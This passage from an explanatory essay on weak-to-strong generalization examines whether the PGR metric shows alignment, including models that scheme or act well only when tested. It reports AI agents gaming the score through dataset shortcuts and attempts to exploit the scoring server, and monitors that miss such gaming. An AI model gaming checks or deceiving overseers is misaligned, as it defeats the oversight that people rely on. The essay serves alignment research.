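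They also swapped the models, so that the better one supervised the worse one. The misfit then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when they had little pretraining data, because the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one. A large disagreement is therefore a good sign only if the student is the better model. People can measure how often an AI disagrees with them without gold labels, but they can't tell from the disagreement alone who is right.

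The theorem also treats every disagreement as movement toward the right answers. Charikar and colleagues point out that this may not hold for classification, where the type of error can matter, as it did in the experiments with flipped labels.

### Will stronger models imitate people?

Language models get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say from pretraining on human writing. The students in weak-to-strong experiments had no comparable practice at predicting what small language models will say. Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may therefore be a bigger problem for superhuman models than for the students in these experiments, which may make today's results look better than they should.

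Demski argues that the student should eventually imitate the supervisor even if imitation lacks this advantage. If the student keeps getting stronger while the supervisor stays the same, at some point the student should be able to model the supervisor accurately, errors included, and with enough weak labels it will learn to do so. He compares this to human students who learn to guess what the teacher wants to hear.

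This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copied less. Demski's explanation is that exact imitation takes far more ability than one might expect. Software that faithfully imitates an old game console needs a much more powerful computer than the console. Similarly, a student could know everything its supervisor knows and still be unable to reproduce the supervisor's behavior. If he is right, copying might decrease with size at first and increase later, and the original experiments may have covered only the decrease.

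Demski illustrates this with a weak model that expects a series of coin flips to be either all heads or all tails, with equal probability. If researchers draw each flip from it separately, they get a mixture of heads and tails. A student that considers only the same two possibilities can't imitate this mixture. One commenter objected that the example is unfair because a teacher with those beliefs would produce all heads or all tails. Demski himself calls drawing the flips separately a drastic simplification.

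The argument doesn't establish how large the gap has to be before the student learns to imitate the supervisor. Whether this happens may also depend on the pretraining data. Demski points out that the student could learn to mimic the weak model much more easily if that data contained a lot of the weak model's text. For human supervisors, nearly all of the data would be human-written text.

Demski proposes limiting the weak model's total influence. Each weak label would count as partial evidence, and later labels would count for less and less. Suppose the first label doubled the odds of a hypothesis and each further label carried half as much evidence as the one before. Then no number of labels could raise the odds more than fourfold, so the student would never have overwhelming evidence for mimicking its supervisor. Demski says the formal details still need work, and he doesn't think the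 proposal makes superhuman performance any more likely.

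## Does a high score show that the student has adopted the supervisor's intent?

A student could avoid all of its supervisor's mistakes and still not be trying to do what its supervisor wants, like the accountant who filed perfect tax returns but invested the bakery owner's savings for his own benefit. The main charge against PGR is that it can't detect such a student. Written out, the argument is:

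1. PGR depends only on the accuracies of three models.
2. On the tasks that researchers use, accuracy shows what a model can tell apart when someone asks.
3. A model can tell good behavior from bad without acting on the difference.
4. Therefore, a high PGR can't show that a student has adopted its supervisor's intent.

### Two students with 800 right answers

PGR counts a serious mistake the same as a trivial one. Suppose a manager wants a model to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about her company's software. In 200 of them, she asks whether a piece of code is free of security holes, and she needs true answers to these most.

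| | Security questions right (of 200) | Other questions right (of 800) | Total | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 140 | 560 | 700 | |
| Student A | 160 | 640 | 800 | 0.5 |
| Student B | 0 | 800 | 800 | 0.5 |
| Strong ceiling | 180 | 720 | 900 | |

Student A makes mistakes at random. Student B answers every question correctly except those about whether code is safe, which it always gets wrong.

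B has the ability to answer the security questions correctly. A model that guessed would get about 100 of them right, so getting none right takes as much information as getting all of them right. If the manager knew about the pattern, she could reverse B's security answers and have 1,000 correct answers, more than the ceiling model gives her. Because she doesn't know, B is much worse for her than A.

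B may have misread the security questions as asking whether the code *has* holes, or it may have been deliberately hiding the holes. The results would look the same in either case, so they don't show that B is malicious.

Researchers can partly fix this by calculating PGR separately for each kind of question. On the security questions alone, A's PGR is still 0.5 and B's is −3.5. But researchers have to know in advance which questions matter and have enough of them with gold labels. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions were about security, a student could get all 10 wrong and still be 99% accurate.

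Most averages have this weakness, so it isn't specific to intent. The objection depends more on the difference between judging and acting.

### Judging and acting

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the student judges something, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two responses is better. The reward modeling experiments also end with this judgment. In the 2024 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues write that they don't study the next step, in which an assistant learns from the reward model's scores. They assume the goal is an accurate reward model.

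In the original paper, Burns and colleagues call a model honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true. Gold labels test whether answers are true. Yet when the paper lists abilities that could help with alignment, the one it gives for honesty is judging whether a statement is true or false, which a skilled liar can also do.

Models don't automatically use the knowledge they contain, which is one reason companies fine-tune them. Other researchers have built experiments that set a model's knowledge against its behavior.

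However, PGR measures how a model behaves, not only what it can tell apart. In chess, the student chooses a move. Even on a yes-or-no task, answering is a behavior, and the experiments with linear probes showed that a model's answers can fall short of its knowledge. PGR counts only the answers, so knowledge the student doesn't use doesn't raise its score.

Defenders can make the stronger point that alignment includes doing what the supervisor intends where the supervisor can't check. In the software example, each student got at least 100 questions right that its supervisor got wrong, so the supervisor couldn't have corrected the student on those questions.

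This is probably the best evidence about alignment that PGR provides, but a typical experiment gives the student no reason to answer differently. The accountant had nothing to gain from errors in the bakery owner's tax returns, so he also got the details right that she couldn't check. His motives made a difference only when commissions were involved.

### Measuring conduct with a similar ratio

A ratio like PGR can measure what models do. In August 2026, Anthropic reported experiments in which its model Claude worked as a researcher and looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, including deception, sycophancy and cheating on assigned tasks. Anthropic measured success by the share of the "safety gap" closed:

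safety gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The scores come from tests of how a model behaves. The upper reference point is a perfect score, so nobody has to train a ceiling model. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehavior.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The weaker model improved the stronger one's conduct, but it did so by designing a training method instead of only supplying labels.

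These scores are closer than accuracy on science questions to what people usually mean by alignment. They still don't reveal the model's motives, because a model that recognized the tests and behaved well only during them would also close the gap. Anthropic calls such tests proxies for real-world misalignment and didn't check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

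### What a high score rules out

A high PGR is some evidence that the student has adopted the supervisor's intent, so the conclusion that PGR "can't show" adopted intent is right only in the sense that PGR can't prove it.

Suppose someone considers three explanations of a student's behavior equally likely. The student may have adopted the supervisor's intent, it may imitate the supervisor, or it may have some other aim but answer correctly on tests. Suppose also that a PGR above 0.8 has a 90% chance of occurring if the student has adopted the intent, 10% if it imitates, and 90% if it has another aim. After seeing such a score, the probabilities become:

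| | Before | After a high PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the intent | 33% | 47% |
| Imitates the supervisor | 33% | 5% |
| Has another aim but answers correctly | 33% | 47% |

A high score is good evidence that the student isn't just imitating the supervisor. But it doesn't change the odds between a student that has adopted the supervisor's intent and one that has another aim, and neither would more high scores on the same kind of test.

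The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the person had given another aim only a 1% chance and divided the rest equally, the probability of adopted intent would have risen from 49.5% to 88%. Burns and colleagues assume something like this in their plan, where they treat pretrained models as having no long-term goals. People who accept that assumption can reasonably find a high PGR encouraging, but those who doubt it can't use PGR to settle whether the student has adopted the supervisor's intent.

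Ansh therefore recommends judging methods under two separate assumptions, one where the strong model isn't scheming against people and one where it is. The usual weak-to-strong experiment fits the first assumption. If the model is scheming, Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that the method works, but doesn't consider this fatal. Jan Leike, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, expects superhuman models to know when people are trusting them without being able to check. He calls this "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

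### Labels, intent and gold labels

A student can learn to match its supervisor's labels, the supervisor's intent, or the gold labels. All three can differ, but the experimenters treat the intent and the gold labels as the same thing, so in most weak-to-strong datasets the only visible difference is that the supervisor's labels contain mistakes.

Suppose a newspaper editor wants a model to reject letters that could get her paper sued. She labels some examples in a hurry, rejecting every letter that sounds angry. Researchers then test the model against gold labels from website moderators, whose rule was to reject abusive messages.

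| Kind of letter | Number | Editor's label | Editor's intent | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 700 | Print | Print | Print |
| Polite letter that falsely accuses a butcher of fraud | 100 | Print | Reject | Print |
| Angry letter about parking, with no insults | 100 | Reject | Print | Print |
| Letter that calls the mayor an idiot | 100 | Reject | Print | Reject |

The editor's labels match the gold labels on 900 of the 1,000 letters. If the ceiling model matches all 1,000, a student that copies the editor's labels perfectly gets a PGR of 0. A student that does exactly what she wants matches 800 and gets a PGR of −1. A student that applies the moderators' rule gets a PGR of 1, even though it prints the letter about the butcher.

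In a real project, someone would probably notice if the gold labels were for a different task. The mismatch is harder to notice when the labels are for nearly the right task, for example when they record which answers people found helpful but the supervisor wants true answers.

Demski is interested in a similar problem, learning from toy models. Nobody can write down everything people value, but people can write down rough approximations, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treatments by how much they lengthen and improve patients' lives. Someone who used this measure to teach an AI would want the AI to learn what the measure is meant to capture, including the things the measure leaves out. An AI that learned the measure itself would have learned the supervisor's labels without learning the intent behind them.

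### Whose intent is it?

The editor can look at the letter about the butcher and say that she never meant to print it. The small model in a weak-to-strong experiment can't do the same, because its only intent is the one researchers ascribe to it. Similarly, if we say that a faulty thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, we are describing what the person who set it wants.

OpenAI's announcement refers to the supervisor's intent, while EleutherAI writes that the student should ideally learn "the intended task". EleutherAI's wording fits the experiments better, because the people running them, rather than the supervisor, intend the task.

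A high PGR also doesn't mean that the supervisor's intent is good. Yao and colleagues note that a malicious supervisor could in theory use weak-to-strong methods to amplify undesirable behavior. The methods can still concern alignment, because under Christiano's definition an assistant that tries to do what its employer wants is aligned with that employer, even if the employer is a criminal.

The supervisor may sometimes have no settled intent for the student to adopt. The plan in the original paper assumes people can align an AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first answering hard philosophical questions about human values. A forum commenter objected that the AI researcher would probably have to answer such questions itself, and that nobody would know whether it had succeeded. Someone suggested in reply that the AI might not have to if people used it only for uncontroversial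 goals, such as longer lives. That would make the supervisor's intent clearer, but people would give up much of what they hope to get from superhuman AI.

### Learning what a weaker teacher means

One reply to the charge is that working out what a supervisor means is part of alignment. This was the central point of a 2025 exchange on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The exchange began with a post that described weak-to-strong generalization as a model of supervising superhuman AI.

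The poster asked whether weak-to-strong generalization was an alignment technique, and what such a technique would be. The poster complained that in some discussions the term seemed to mean only the hope that a powerful model would generalize well from flawed labels. The poster also asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model wasn't deceptive and could label the data itself. This is a fair question, given how well some strong models do without a supervisor.

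The one person who answered defined the research area as the study of how a stronger student learns what a weaker teacher is "trying" to demonstrate. They thought this wasn't specific enough to be an alignment technique, but that it could become one if researchers specified how people would give demonstrations and how the AI would use them. They also thought the eventual teachers should be people.

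This is a good defense of the research, since an AI that can't work out what people mean will often fail to do what they want. It is a weaker defense of PGR, because published scores mostly come from experiments in which the teacher isn't trying to demonstrate anything. And even with a human teacher, a student can understand an intent without adopting it, as the accountant did with the bakery owner's.

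The original paper treats imitation of the supervisor as a failure, but one commenter wrote that it might sound like great news if a superhuman model learned people's preferences exactly as they expressed them.

The commenter reasoned that people may know which outcomes they want without knowing which actions lead to them. If they had to choose between two actions they couldn't understand, they would choose almost at random, and their labels would no longer express their preferences. The commenter expected people to notice this and stop labeling. They could instead train the model to follow instructions on tasks they can check, and then tell it to do a good job and not hurt anyone.

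This would work if the model learned to follow all instructions, which the commenter thought was more natural than learning to follow them only on tasks humans can do. It would fail if the model were deceptive, but the commenter thought the other methods would also fail in that case.

The commenter also doubted that the experiments matched this story, in which the supervisor has the right values but doesn't understand the task well enough to apply them. When a small reward model scores the worse of two responses higher, it may have misunderstood the responses, or it may not have learned what people value. Both kinds of mistake affect PGR in the same way.

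Another commenter suggested that the student could investigate what its supervisor means:

1. The student predicts both the supervisor's label and the right answer, and forms hypotheses about why they differ. One hypothesis might be that flattery raises a response's rating without making it better.
2. It looks for the hypotheses that would change the most answers.
3. It writes new test cases that would distinguish between these hypotheses and are simple enough for the supervisor to label correctly.
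4. It sends them to the supervisor and trains on the results.

A third commenter liked the idea but warned that a student that gets better at learning how its supervisor judges may also learn any systematic mistakes the supervisor makes, and so perform worse. Its performance would improve again only after it learned how far the supervisor wants it to rely on its own judgment.

None of the commenters reported testing these ideas. A student that asked such questions would give better evidence of trying to understand its supervisor than one that only scored well. A schemer could ask them too, so asking them wouldn't prove that the student had adopted the supervisor's intent.

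### Using the student's judgments to train other models

Perhaps the student doesn't need to adopt anyone's intent. If training draws out what the student knows about safety or honesty, people can use its judgments to train a different model, and it is that model's behavior that matters. Burns and colleagues suggest that even if the judgments weren't robust enough for a reward model, people could question the student as an "oracle" while they developed a more reliable method.

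Two experiments on unsupervised elicitation support this reply. In one, Wen and colleagues found that a chat assistant trained without human labels did as well on average as one trained with them. Each trained for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, and the one without human labels learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat.

Alizadeh and colleagues did something similar with moral judgments. They generated labels for 4,000 examples without supervision, trained a reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of the data for a final reward model. The final model judged 71.3% to 75.4% of test cases correctly, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. They then trained an assistant with each of these two reward models and concluded that the approach could improve alignment without additional human labels.

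These results show that judgments elicited from a model can train a useful assistant. But neither experiment used a weak supervisor's labels, so the results don't show that a high PGR predicts a useful assistant.

Accuracy and usefulness may also differ because, during reinforcement learning, the assistant tries many responses and learns to repeat those that get high ratings, including any the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model wrongly approves one in every 1,000 harmful responses. This would hardly affect its accuracy on a test. But if its mistakes are independent, an assistant that tries 1,000 different harmful responses has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the reward model approves, and training would then make that response more common.

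Burns and colleagues assume that the judgments they elicit will withstand this, or that alignment will need only a little such training. They list testing this assumption as future work, and Leike called it an important question the team hadn't studied.

Accuracy can also understate how useful a reward model is. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that score each step of a solution and are trained without step labels or checks of the final answers. They were useful for choosing between solutions and for reinforcement learning even though they located errors imperfectly. The paper calls accuracy an incomplete proxy for usefulness and cites evidence that the most accurate reward models aren't always the best for training. So a reward model's PGR, whether modest or high, might not show how good an assistant it would train.

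The student's motives also matter when it is used as a judge. If the bakery owner asked the accountant to grade a trainee's advice rather than give his own, the accountant could give the highest marks to advice that earned him commissions. Student B from the software example would be even worse as a reward model, because it would reward another AI for writing code with security holes.

Leike proposes combining many checks. A model's claims should agree with those of copies trained on human labels, with its own answers to differently worded questions, and with what researchers find inside it. A model that passed every check would either be telling the truth or be "an incredibly consistent liar". Leike hopes that, with enough checks, lying consistently would take more ability than the model has. Weak-to-strong training would then help catch dishonesty even if a high PGR couldn't rule it out.

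### How much of the charge survives?

Demski considers weak-to-strong generalization relevant to alignment, though he can see why someone would see only capabilities in it, and he doesn't think all of alignment should be understood in these terms. He thinks a method that made models generalize correctly in every practical situation would solve alignment and also produce superintelligence, but a more modest success wouldn't necessarily solve alignment. He says one of the paper's original researchers told him they hadn't been working on the method because it sometimes fails. He sees the poor results on reward modeling as a particular limitation, since many alignment plans depend on reward models. Some later experiments with other preference data had much better results.

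PGR partly measures alignment as well as capabilities. A model with all the necessary knowledge would still get a low score if it imitated its supervisor or answered a different question from the one the researchers intended, and avoiding these failures is part of alignment.

A high PGR does not show that the student has adopted its supervisor's intent, because a student that gives the same answers for some other reason would get the same score. The difference matters little if the student only answers yes-or-no questions and has no goals of its own, but much more if it will later act on its own or if other models will learn from its judgments.

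## What happened when AI agents were set to maximise the score?

Most published PGRs come from studies in which researchers tried a handful of methods and reported how each one did. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues described an experiment in which AI agents spent hundreds of hours trying to maximise the score. The agents got it close to 1 on a chat task. On other tasks, they found ways to score well that had nothing to do with weak supervision.

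### Nine agents and a scoring server

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two openly available models with half a billion and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues chose them because the gap between them was large and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. They built three tasks with two possible answers, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar test set:

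| Task | Source of training data and familiar test | Source of unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot response is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this math solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME, a hard competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. The methods were basic training on weak labels, training only on labels the supervisor was confident about, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

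Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace for training models and analyzing data, and they shared findings and code. The workspaces contained no gold labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

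Each agent had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much each training example counts. When the researchers left the suggestions out, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and did worse, though they still reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the two researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. But it shows that a week of competent tuning can leave most of the gap unrecovered even when much better methods exist. A low PGR may therefore reflect the methods people tried as much as the limits of weak supervision.

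### Rewarding consistent answers

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.93 by looking for consistency. A good judge should prefer the same response whichever one comes first. The method works like this:

1. **Find a consistent distinction.** Show the strong model each pair of responses in both orders. Train a contrast-consistent probe, which needs no labels, to give confident verdicts that don't depend on the order. Try this at every layer of the model and keep the probe that fits best.
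2. **Decide which side means "better".** The probe divides the responses into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is the good one. Choose the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. **Weight the examples.** If the probe and the weak label agree on an example, give it a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, give it only a small fraction of the lower one.
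4. **Fine-tune briefly.** Train the strong model for one pass on examples drawn according to these weights, using the supervisor's probabilities as labels.
5. **Refine by evolutionary search.** Make small random changes to the fine-tuned weights and move toward the changes that make the model's answers more consistent and more confident.
6. **Combine.** Repeat the process 16 times and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

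The evolutionary search uses 200 randomly chosen training examples at a time, without labels. For each one, it calculates:

fitness = (1 − |p − q|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the model's probability that response A is better when A comes first, and q is the same probability when A comes second. If both are 90%, fitness is 1 × 0.8, or 0.8. If the model favors whichever response comes first, p might be 90% and q 10%, and fitness is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A model that is always undecided gets 0.

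But if p and q are both 10%, fitness is again 0.8. A model that confidently prefers the worse response every time gets the same fitness as one that prefers the better response. The search can sharpen a distinction the model already makes, but only the weak labels, in steps 2 and 4, determine which side of that distinction is treated as better.

Step 2 requires very little information from the supervisor, like the choice between truth and political leaning. If the probe separates good responses from bad ones 80% of the time, the weak labels are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, using a hundred weak labels to choose the direction would give the right one nearly 90% of the time.

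### Correcting the weak labels

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence that might be wrong. It first has the untrained strong model choose the better response, using several prompts and showing the responses in both orders. The average answer gives the strong model's preference, and the variation between prompts indicates how stable that preference is.

The method then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples. It has no gold labels to check against, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's opinions. Finally, it combines the two sources using Bayes' rule:

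P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better)

The last term is the strong model's prediction. The method adjusts the confidence of the result and uses it as the label for training the student. The trained student should be more accurate than the untrained model, so the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors, recalculates the labels, and retrains. It does this twice.

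Suppose the strong model assigns a 70% probability to A being better, and the weak supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the combined probability that A is better is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 61%, and the student learns to prefer A despite the supervisor's label. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or 21%, and the student learns to prefer B.

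When the supervisor is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, its label overrules the strong model only if its estimated reliability is higher than the strong model's confidence. If its labels are no better than chance, they have no effect and the student trains on the strong model's predictions.

### How much came from the supervisor?

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which differ in how much they rely on the strong model:

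| Method | What it uses from the supervisor | What it uses from the strong model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe and evolutionary search | The direction of the probe, and labels for one pass of training | Internal activations and consistency between answers | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Each label, weighted by its estimated reliability | Its opinions before training | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Labels for half of the examples | Internal representations, used to choose examples whose labels fit those of similar ones | 0.75 |
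| Two-phase curriculum | All the labels, starting with the more confident half | Nothing beyond ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Labels for training the first copies of the student | Those copies' predictions, and how much the model learns from each example | 0.62 |

The highest-scoring method relies heavily on the strong model's own structure, which supports the view that PGR largely measures elicitation. But the two-phase curriculum got 0.68 without using the strong model's predictions. It trains the student for two passes on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then for three passes on all the labels at half the learning rate. So careful use of the weak labels could apparently recover most of the gap.

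That result is a little puzzling, because the human researchers had also tried training on confident weak labels and got no more than 0.23. The second phase may matter a great deal, or the agents may have found much better settings. Some of the difference could also be luck, since the agents could keep trying until something scored well.

Unsupervised elicitation was among the methods the researchers tuned by hand, so it also scored at most 0.23. Not every method, then, could draw out the strong model's ability. Telling how much the supervisor contributed to the consistency method's result, though, would require a run with random labels in step 4 and the correct direction in step 2.

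The 0.93 may also depend on how the ceiling was measured. The consistency method combines 16 trained models and has each answer every question in both orders. If the ceiling came from one ordinary fine-tuning run, part of the 0.93 reflects this averaging, which could have improved the ceiling too. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 78.6% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.93. If the same averaging would have raised the ceiling to 82%, PGR falls to 0.85.

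### Good scores without weak supervision

On math and coding, agents found several methods that used neither the weak supervisor's labels nor the student's latent ability:

- **Choosing the most common answer.** The math data contained several solutions to each problem, and the most frequent final answer was often right. An agent could mark solutions with that answer as correct without knowing any math.
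- **Recognizing who wrote the code.** The programs came from several language models, some better at coding than others. An agent worked out how to group the programs by author and which groups contained more correct ones.
- **Running the code.** Agents wrote tests for the programs, ran them, and labeled the programs according to the results.

Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring system itself. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the experiment.

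Running the code differs from the other two because a sensible programmer would do it to find out whether a program works. It is a failure here because the experiment is supposed to represent tasks that people can't check, and a method that depends on checking the answer won't help with those.

PGR doesn't distinguish any of this from successful weak-to-strong training, because an accurate prediction counts the same whether it came from the student's understanding or from whoever wrote the code. This problem is more basic than elicitation, where the score at least reflects something about the student, namely an ability it already had. When an agent picks the most common answer, the score reflects something about the dataset instead.

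Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts, for example by balancing the coding labels. But none of them predicted the shortcuts the agents found, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the main search, since it was harder to game, and kept math and coding for testing the resulting methods.

Methods that exploited patterns in the math and coding data also did well on the harder, unfamiliar test sets, so those tests didn't expose the shortcuts either. Testing on different questions reveals a shortcut only if the pattern it relies on is missing from them, and the most common answer can be a good guess on a competition problem too.

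### Choosing the best of many attempts

The agents could submit predictions without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods rather than to make a final, independent measurement. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.

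Selection like this inflates the winning score even without any cheating. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good methods and luck gives their PGRs a standard deviation of 0.05. The best one will score about 0.13 too high on average. An error of that size matters when comparing 0.93 with 0.97, but it is too small to explain the rise from 0.23.

Only very strict limits on submissions, such as about ten over hundreds of hours, suppressed the gaming. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and gamed the score in the same ways.

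The researchers also checked whether the agents were just adding tricks that fit only one dataset. They tracked the length of each method's code and plain outline, and had Claude rate the code's complexity. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then stayed almost flat while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring, but a lucky random starting point can raise PGR without adding code, so the later gains could still include some overfitting.

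### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude

A better check is to try a method on a task it wasn't developed for. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' chat methods on math and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods.

The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on coding. The other method, which relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, achieved 0.75 on math but made performance worse on coding. Such reliance can do harm because, under Bayes' rule, a strong model's confident wrong answer will outweigh the supervisor's correct one.

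These are the most convincing results in the experiment, because the agents hadn't optimized the methods for math or coding. They suggest that at least one of the methods does more than exploit the chat data. But two methods and two new tasks are a small sample, and all three tasks used the same pair of small models.

Anthropic also tried one method at a much larger scale, training Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which chat responses people find more helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective" method in its summary, and identifies it in the detailed report as the posterior label method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The methods with the highest PGRs may therefore never have been tested in production.

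The researchers think the method failed because the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. In the earlier example, if the strong model gives A only a 51% chance and a supervisor with 60% reliability chooses B, the combined probability for A is 41%. The student still learns to prefer B, so it trains on nearly the same labels as before.

They suspect that they didn't elicit the model's preferences well, since they only asked it to choose between "A" and "B" with a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. The trial shows that a PGR of 0.78 on a pair of small models was a poor guide to how much the method would help in practice, though one unsuccessful trial doesn't show that the agents' methods can't work on large models.

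Methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed in the experiment, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. Agents that optimize PGR on small models would discard these methods.

### Is PGR a good target?

The strongest argument for PGR as a target is that it lets researchers measure progress. Leike, who also worked on the 2026 experiment, makes this argument in *Alignment is not solved*. He lists weak-to-strong generalization among the areas of alignment research where PGR has made progress measurable, and he expects that such areas can be automated even if much of alignment research can't. The increase in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days is good evidence for this, since agents could not have tested so many ideas if people had to judge each result.

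Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives PGR as an example of a measure that people designed and AI agents now optimize. The paper argues that people still have to judge whether agents are improving the property people care about or only the number. It also warns that optimization tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

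Wen and colleagues say they could understand the methods the agents used in the April experiment, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect checking to get harder if agents optimize only for results, and suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

AI monitors can help, but they miss a lot. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 research tasks, including the April experiment's environment. The best monitor scored only about 65 out of 100 at locating the commands that gamed a score.

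Agents may do better research once they can't raise their score any further. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe asking agents to plant in a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The researchers considered this by far their most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way. In another project, where an AI judge scored a blog post, the agents mostly chased random variation in the judge's scores. These are only a few runs, but they suggest that pursuing a score can distract agents from the work it was meant to encourage.

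Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They recommend that agents work on several datasets at once, and that researchers then test the results on entirely new ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) supports the first recommendation. In its experiments on misbehavior, optimizing for a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalized.

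More broadly, Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train AI researchers on "fuzzy" tasks that have no clear standard of success, such as judging how to scope a research project.

The April experiment didn't test whether the agents' methods would work on such tasks. The coding results and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 show that methods can lose much of their benefit even when moved between tasks that people can score. Leike writes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, though it spent much of its effort on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques had little to improve. If he is right, researchers will need better test tasks before they can learn much about this kind of work from a higher PGR.

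## Which tests can separate alignment from elicitation?

The accountant's investment advice tested his motives in a way his tax returns couldn't, because he knew which fund was best and the bakery owner wanted it, but a different fund paid him more.

A test that separates alignment from elicitation needs a case where what the model knows, what its supervisor wants and what the model has reason to do don't all lead to the same answer. On an ordinary benchmark question they do, so a correct answer is consistent with almost any motive. Researchers also need separate evidence that the model knows the right answer, because otherwise a wrong answer might come from ignorance. Datasets with a competing salient feature, such as the political statements, only partly separate the two, since the model gains nothing by following the wrong concept.

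### "Quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately built such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of binary questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels are correct when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follow a false rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition set, for example, Bob's rule accepts 24 + 15 = 49, where the first digit is one too high, and rejects the correct answer, 39.

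The models' activations still encode the correct answers when Bob's name appears. A linear probe trained on correct labels recovers them almost as well in Bob's contexts as in Alice's (ROC AUC 0.862 versus 0.867).

It is harder to find those answers without correct labels for Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained probes while the models answered easy questions for Alice, then applied the probes to hard questions for Bob. Such a probe could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. These are the same for Alice but differ for Bob, so the test is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

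They scored the probes with their own version of PGR, calculated from ROC AUC:

PGR = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's false answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best type of probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. When the questions for Bob were no harder than the training questions, the best probe recovered 89%.

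The models themselves were as untruthful as before. This version of PGR measures how well researchers can extract a model's knowledge, and it can be high even if the model keeps giving false answers. This directly shows that elicitation can succeed without alignment. The result doesn't fully carry over to the original PGR, which is calculated from the student's own answers and would be lower for a student that behaved like Bob's model on the test.

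Probes like these could still make models safer. Mallen and colleagues suggest training one to recognize security holes in code that people can check, then using it on code they can't. They also built a detector that learns the probes' normal outputs on Alice's easy questions and flags unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average ROC AUC of up to 0.95, without seeing any examples of false answers.

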